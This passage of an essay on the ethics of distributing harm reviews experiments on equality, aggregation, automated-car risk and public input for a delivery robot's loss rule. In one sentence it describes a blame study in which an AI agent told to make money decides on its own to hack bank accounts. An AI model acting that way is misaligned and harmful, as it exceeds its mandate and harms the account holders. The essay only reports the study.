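Here C₁ is the single person's exposure in seconds and C is the exposure of each group member. The parameter α is the weight on the worst individual exposure as opposed to the total, and φ allows for extra burden on one person. The estimates for the whole group were α = 0.95 and φ = −10.

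Someone with exactly these values would rather give three people 60 seconds each than give one person more than about 76. If the model held for larger groups, it would take 38 people at 60 seconds to outweigh one person at 180, which corresponds to an exponent of about 3.3 in a power mean of losses. Under the sum rule, three people at 60 seconds would equal that one person, and with squared losses it would take nine. This is a rough guide, because Zoh and colleagues tested groups of no more than four and the estimates of φ varied widely between participants.

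The experiment does not show whether people would choose P2 or P3 for the delivery robot. Participants knew of no difference in the strangers' starting levels, so whoever lost the most also ended up worst off. The worst-off person was also always alone, so participants may have been responding to a single victim rather than to the severity of the harm. Zoh and colleagues suggest that the two tendencies may share a psychological basis.

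In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020) compared benefits and harms directly. They asked 946 students to assign bonus or penalty points to pairs of other students, who would supposedly have to do a longer or shorter task as a result. In one example, the options were +4 for each student, +6 and +4, or +7 and +2. The second option has the highest total.

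In the first study, students chose the equal option about three quarters of the time. In the second, the researchers made that option worse for both recipients, for example by offering +2 each as an alternative to +6 and +4. The table shows how often students in each of the two samples chose the option with the best total.

| Equal option | Bonuses | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13%, 18% | 19%, 23% |
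| Worse for both recipients | 25%, 25% | 58%, 55% |

People therefore cared more about the total when they were dividing harm, which is a good reason not to use experiments on gains to choose a rule for losses. Surprisingly, the table also shows that most students preferred giving both students in a pair 4 points to giving one 6 and the other 4, even though this levelling down takes 2 points from one and helps nobody. This may be partly because the two students in each pair belonged to different groups, defined by which painting they liked, and an equal split avoided favouring either group.

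Equality also matters to people when they can move pain between themselves and someone else. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, participants due to receive more pain than another person transferred some of it to that person, while those due to receive less took on some of the other person's pain.

When decisions repeat, people can equalize harm over time. Bostyn and Roets presented 1,890 participants with a series of dilemmas involving the same potential victims. Their judgments reflected a desire to spread the harm across everyone, as well as the familiar desires to avoid causing harm and to minimize it. A delivery robot that meets the same residents every day is in a similar position, so this finding supports keeping a running total of each resident's losses rather than judging each day separately.

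### One grave harm against many small ones

People are averse to singling out one victim, as Beckers and colleagues discuss, but they do not necessarily become more careful as the number of victims grows. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* reports that people judge the same loss to be less painful for each victim when others suffer it too. In an experiment with real money, summarized in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Harming Many People is Easier than Harming One* (2022), people who were generous to one person often took money from each member of a group of 16. They kept what they took, so self-interest explains part of the contrast. Even so, a designer should not assume that people's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims.

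Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?*, asked members of the public whether enough small harms can ever outweigh a grave one. Common principles for setting health priorities imply that enough very minor burdens can outweigh one very large burden. Among respondents who gave priority to severe burdens, only about a fifth gave answers consistent with that implication. More than half gave answers consistent with limited aggregation, in which many middling burdens can outweigh a grave one but no number of minor burdens can.

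None of the main rules for combining losses works this way. Under the sum, or a power mean of losses with any finite exponent, enough one-point losses outweigh any single loss. If the rule is to minimize the largest loss, even middling losses cannot add up to outweigh a larger one. A designer could imitate limited aggregation by ignoring any loss smaller than, say, a quarter of the largest loss at stake, and adding up the rest. If the robot had to choose between taking 8 points from each of 10 residents and 1 point from each of 90, it would ignore the one-point losses and spare the 10, but it would do the same if the one-point losses fell on 90,000 residents.

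Derek Parfit argued that refusing to add up small benefits or harms can leave everyone worse off if the choice repeats. Philosophy, et cetera's *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) quotes his example of giving one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of others an extra minute each. If a million people face a million such choices, and each person has one chance to gain the year, always choosing the year gives everyone 525,600 extra minutes, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone 999,999, about eleven months more.

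The argument is decisive against treating every choice separately when people take turns facing the grave harm. It is weaker when the same person faces that harm each time, as Cleo does under P1. Applying the chosen rule to each person's total loss over time also avoids the problem, without adding losses across people.

### How people position an automated car

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to place an automated car between two other road users. Participants could move it in 99 steps. The middle position minimized the chance of a collision, and moving closer to either side increased the chance of hitting the road user there. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

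Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With one person on the other side, they shifted it about two steps for each extra passenger, or roughly a tenth of the scale for five passengers against one. People therefore accepted a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely. This pattern fits minimizing expected deaths, but it also fits other rules that weight the number of victims. Participants saw the collision probabilities only as bars, so the size of the shift cannot be used to infer how they traded probability against deaths.

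The results hardly changed when participants imagined themselves as a passenger in the car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up survey, 92 percent of respondents understood this. But participants faced no real risk, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money when their car crashes.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found that people's judgments of accidents depended heavily on whether they took the position of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants tended to protect themselves, although their preference for saving the greater number grew stronger as more lives were at stake. The two studies' results may differ because Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted only a small extra risk, whereas dilemmas about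 unavoidable accidents involve much larger sacrifices.

### Whether it matters that a machine causes the harm

Recent experiments that compare humans with AI systems mostly measure blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one agent tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the agent that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate is an AI rather than another person.

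Some research finds that people blame humans more than machines for harmful actions, but blame machines more for harmful inaction. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that this difference shrinks when the robot looks or behaves more like a person. A penalty with truncated losses would allow a robot to stand by while a lift door closes on Cleo, and residents may resent this if the same pattern of blame applies to everyday side effects.

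People's blame for a harmful choice does not show how they want an agent to divide harm. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* offers closer evidence, citing several studies suggesting that people want humans and machines to make similar choices in road accidents. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that participants' reactions depended more on the moral principle behind a decision than on whether a human or an AI made it. These results give some support for applying findings from experiments with human decision-makers to robots. A more direct test would repeat the pain experiment and tell half the participants that they were choosing a rule for a machine.

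### Should public judgments set the rule?

Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving algorithms on the judgments of the people the algorithms affect. They argue that imposing a risk may be acceptable only if those exposed to it have agreed, and that a representative survey could substitute for their agreement. Survey respondents answer before they know who will be in danger, so self-interest influences them less than it would on the road. If the public does not choose the rule, a manufacturer will, perhaps without noticing that it has made a moral choice. Designers already appeal to public opinion. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, note that most road users prefer to minimize average risk.

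The main objection is that people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study, removing a verbal label eliminated the effect. In the pain experiment, participants protected the single person more often when doing nothing would protect that person. *Playing with Trolleys* found that people are much more willing to decide cases of killing by the number of people involved if they also consider cases of saving. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which judgments changed with people's perspective and with whether they decided intuitively or deliberately.

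A larger sample does not solve this problem. The Moral Machine, an online survey about accidents with automated vehicles, collected almost 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries, according to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. But Roets and colleagues cite later work suggesting that people often prefer to treat everyone equally if they have that option, and a survey that doesn't offer the option can't measure that preference.

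Even stable judgments can be biased. In the second study by Roets and colleagues, students were grouped only by their taste in paintings. When the option with the best total favoured a member of their own group, they chose it in 46 and 48 percent of cases in the study's two samples, compared with 37 and 32 percent when it favoured the other group. A rule learned from such choices could give less protection to people whom the majority sees as outsiders. A vote among residents could likewise give less protection to those near the noisy route if most residents live far from it.

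Averaging people's answers also assumes part of what the survey is supposed to decide. If some residents favour the sum and others maximin, averaging their preferred weights applies a sum rule to the disagreement. In health policy, *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* contrasts adding up preferences with deliberation, in which people examine one another's reasons. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a hybrid method, favoured by some researchers on automated driving, that combines the public's intuitions with expert judgment.

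Public judgments seem most useful for testing a rule and setting its parameters. The finding that people reject unlimited aggregation is a good reason to check how a summed penalty ranks thousands of small delays against one serious injury. The students' preference for 4 points each over 6 for one person and 4 for the other is a much weaker reason to let a robot make one bystander worse off for the sake of equality when nobody else benefits.

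A designer who wants to consult the residents could show them the robot's four plans without saying who would be Ana, Ben or Cleo. Half the residents could see the losses and the other half the final levels, with the starting levels available to both groups. If the first group mostly picked P2 and the second mostly picked P3, the format would probably explain the difference. The designer would then need to ask the residents why they chose as they did before using either answer to set the rule.
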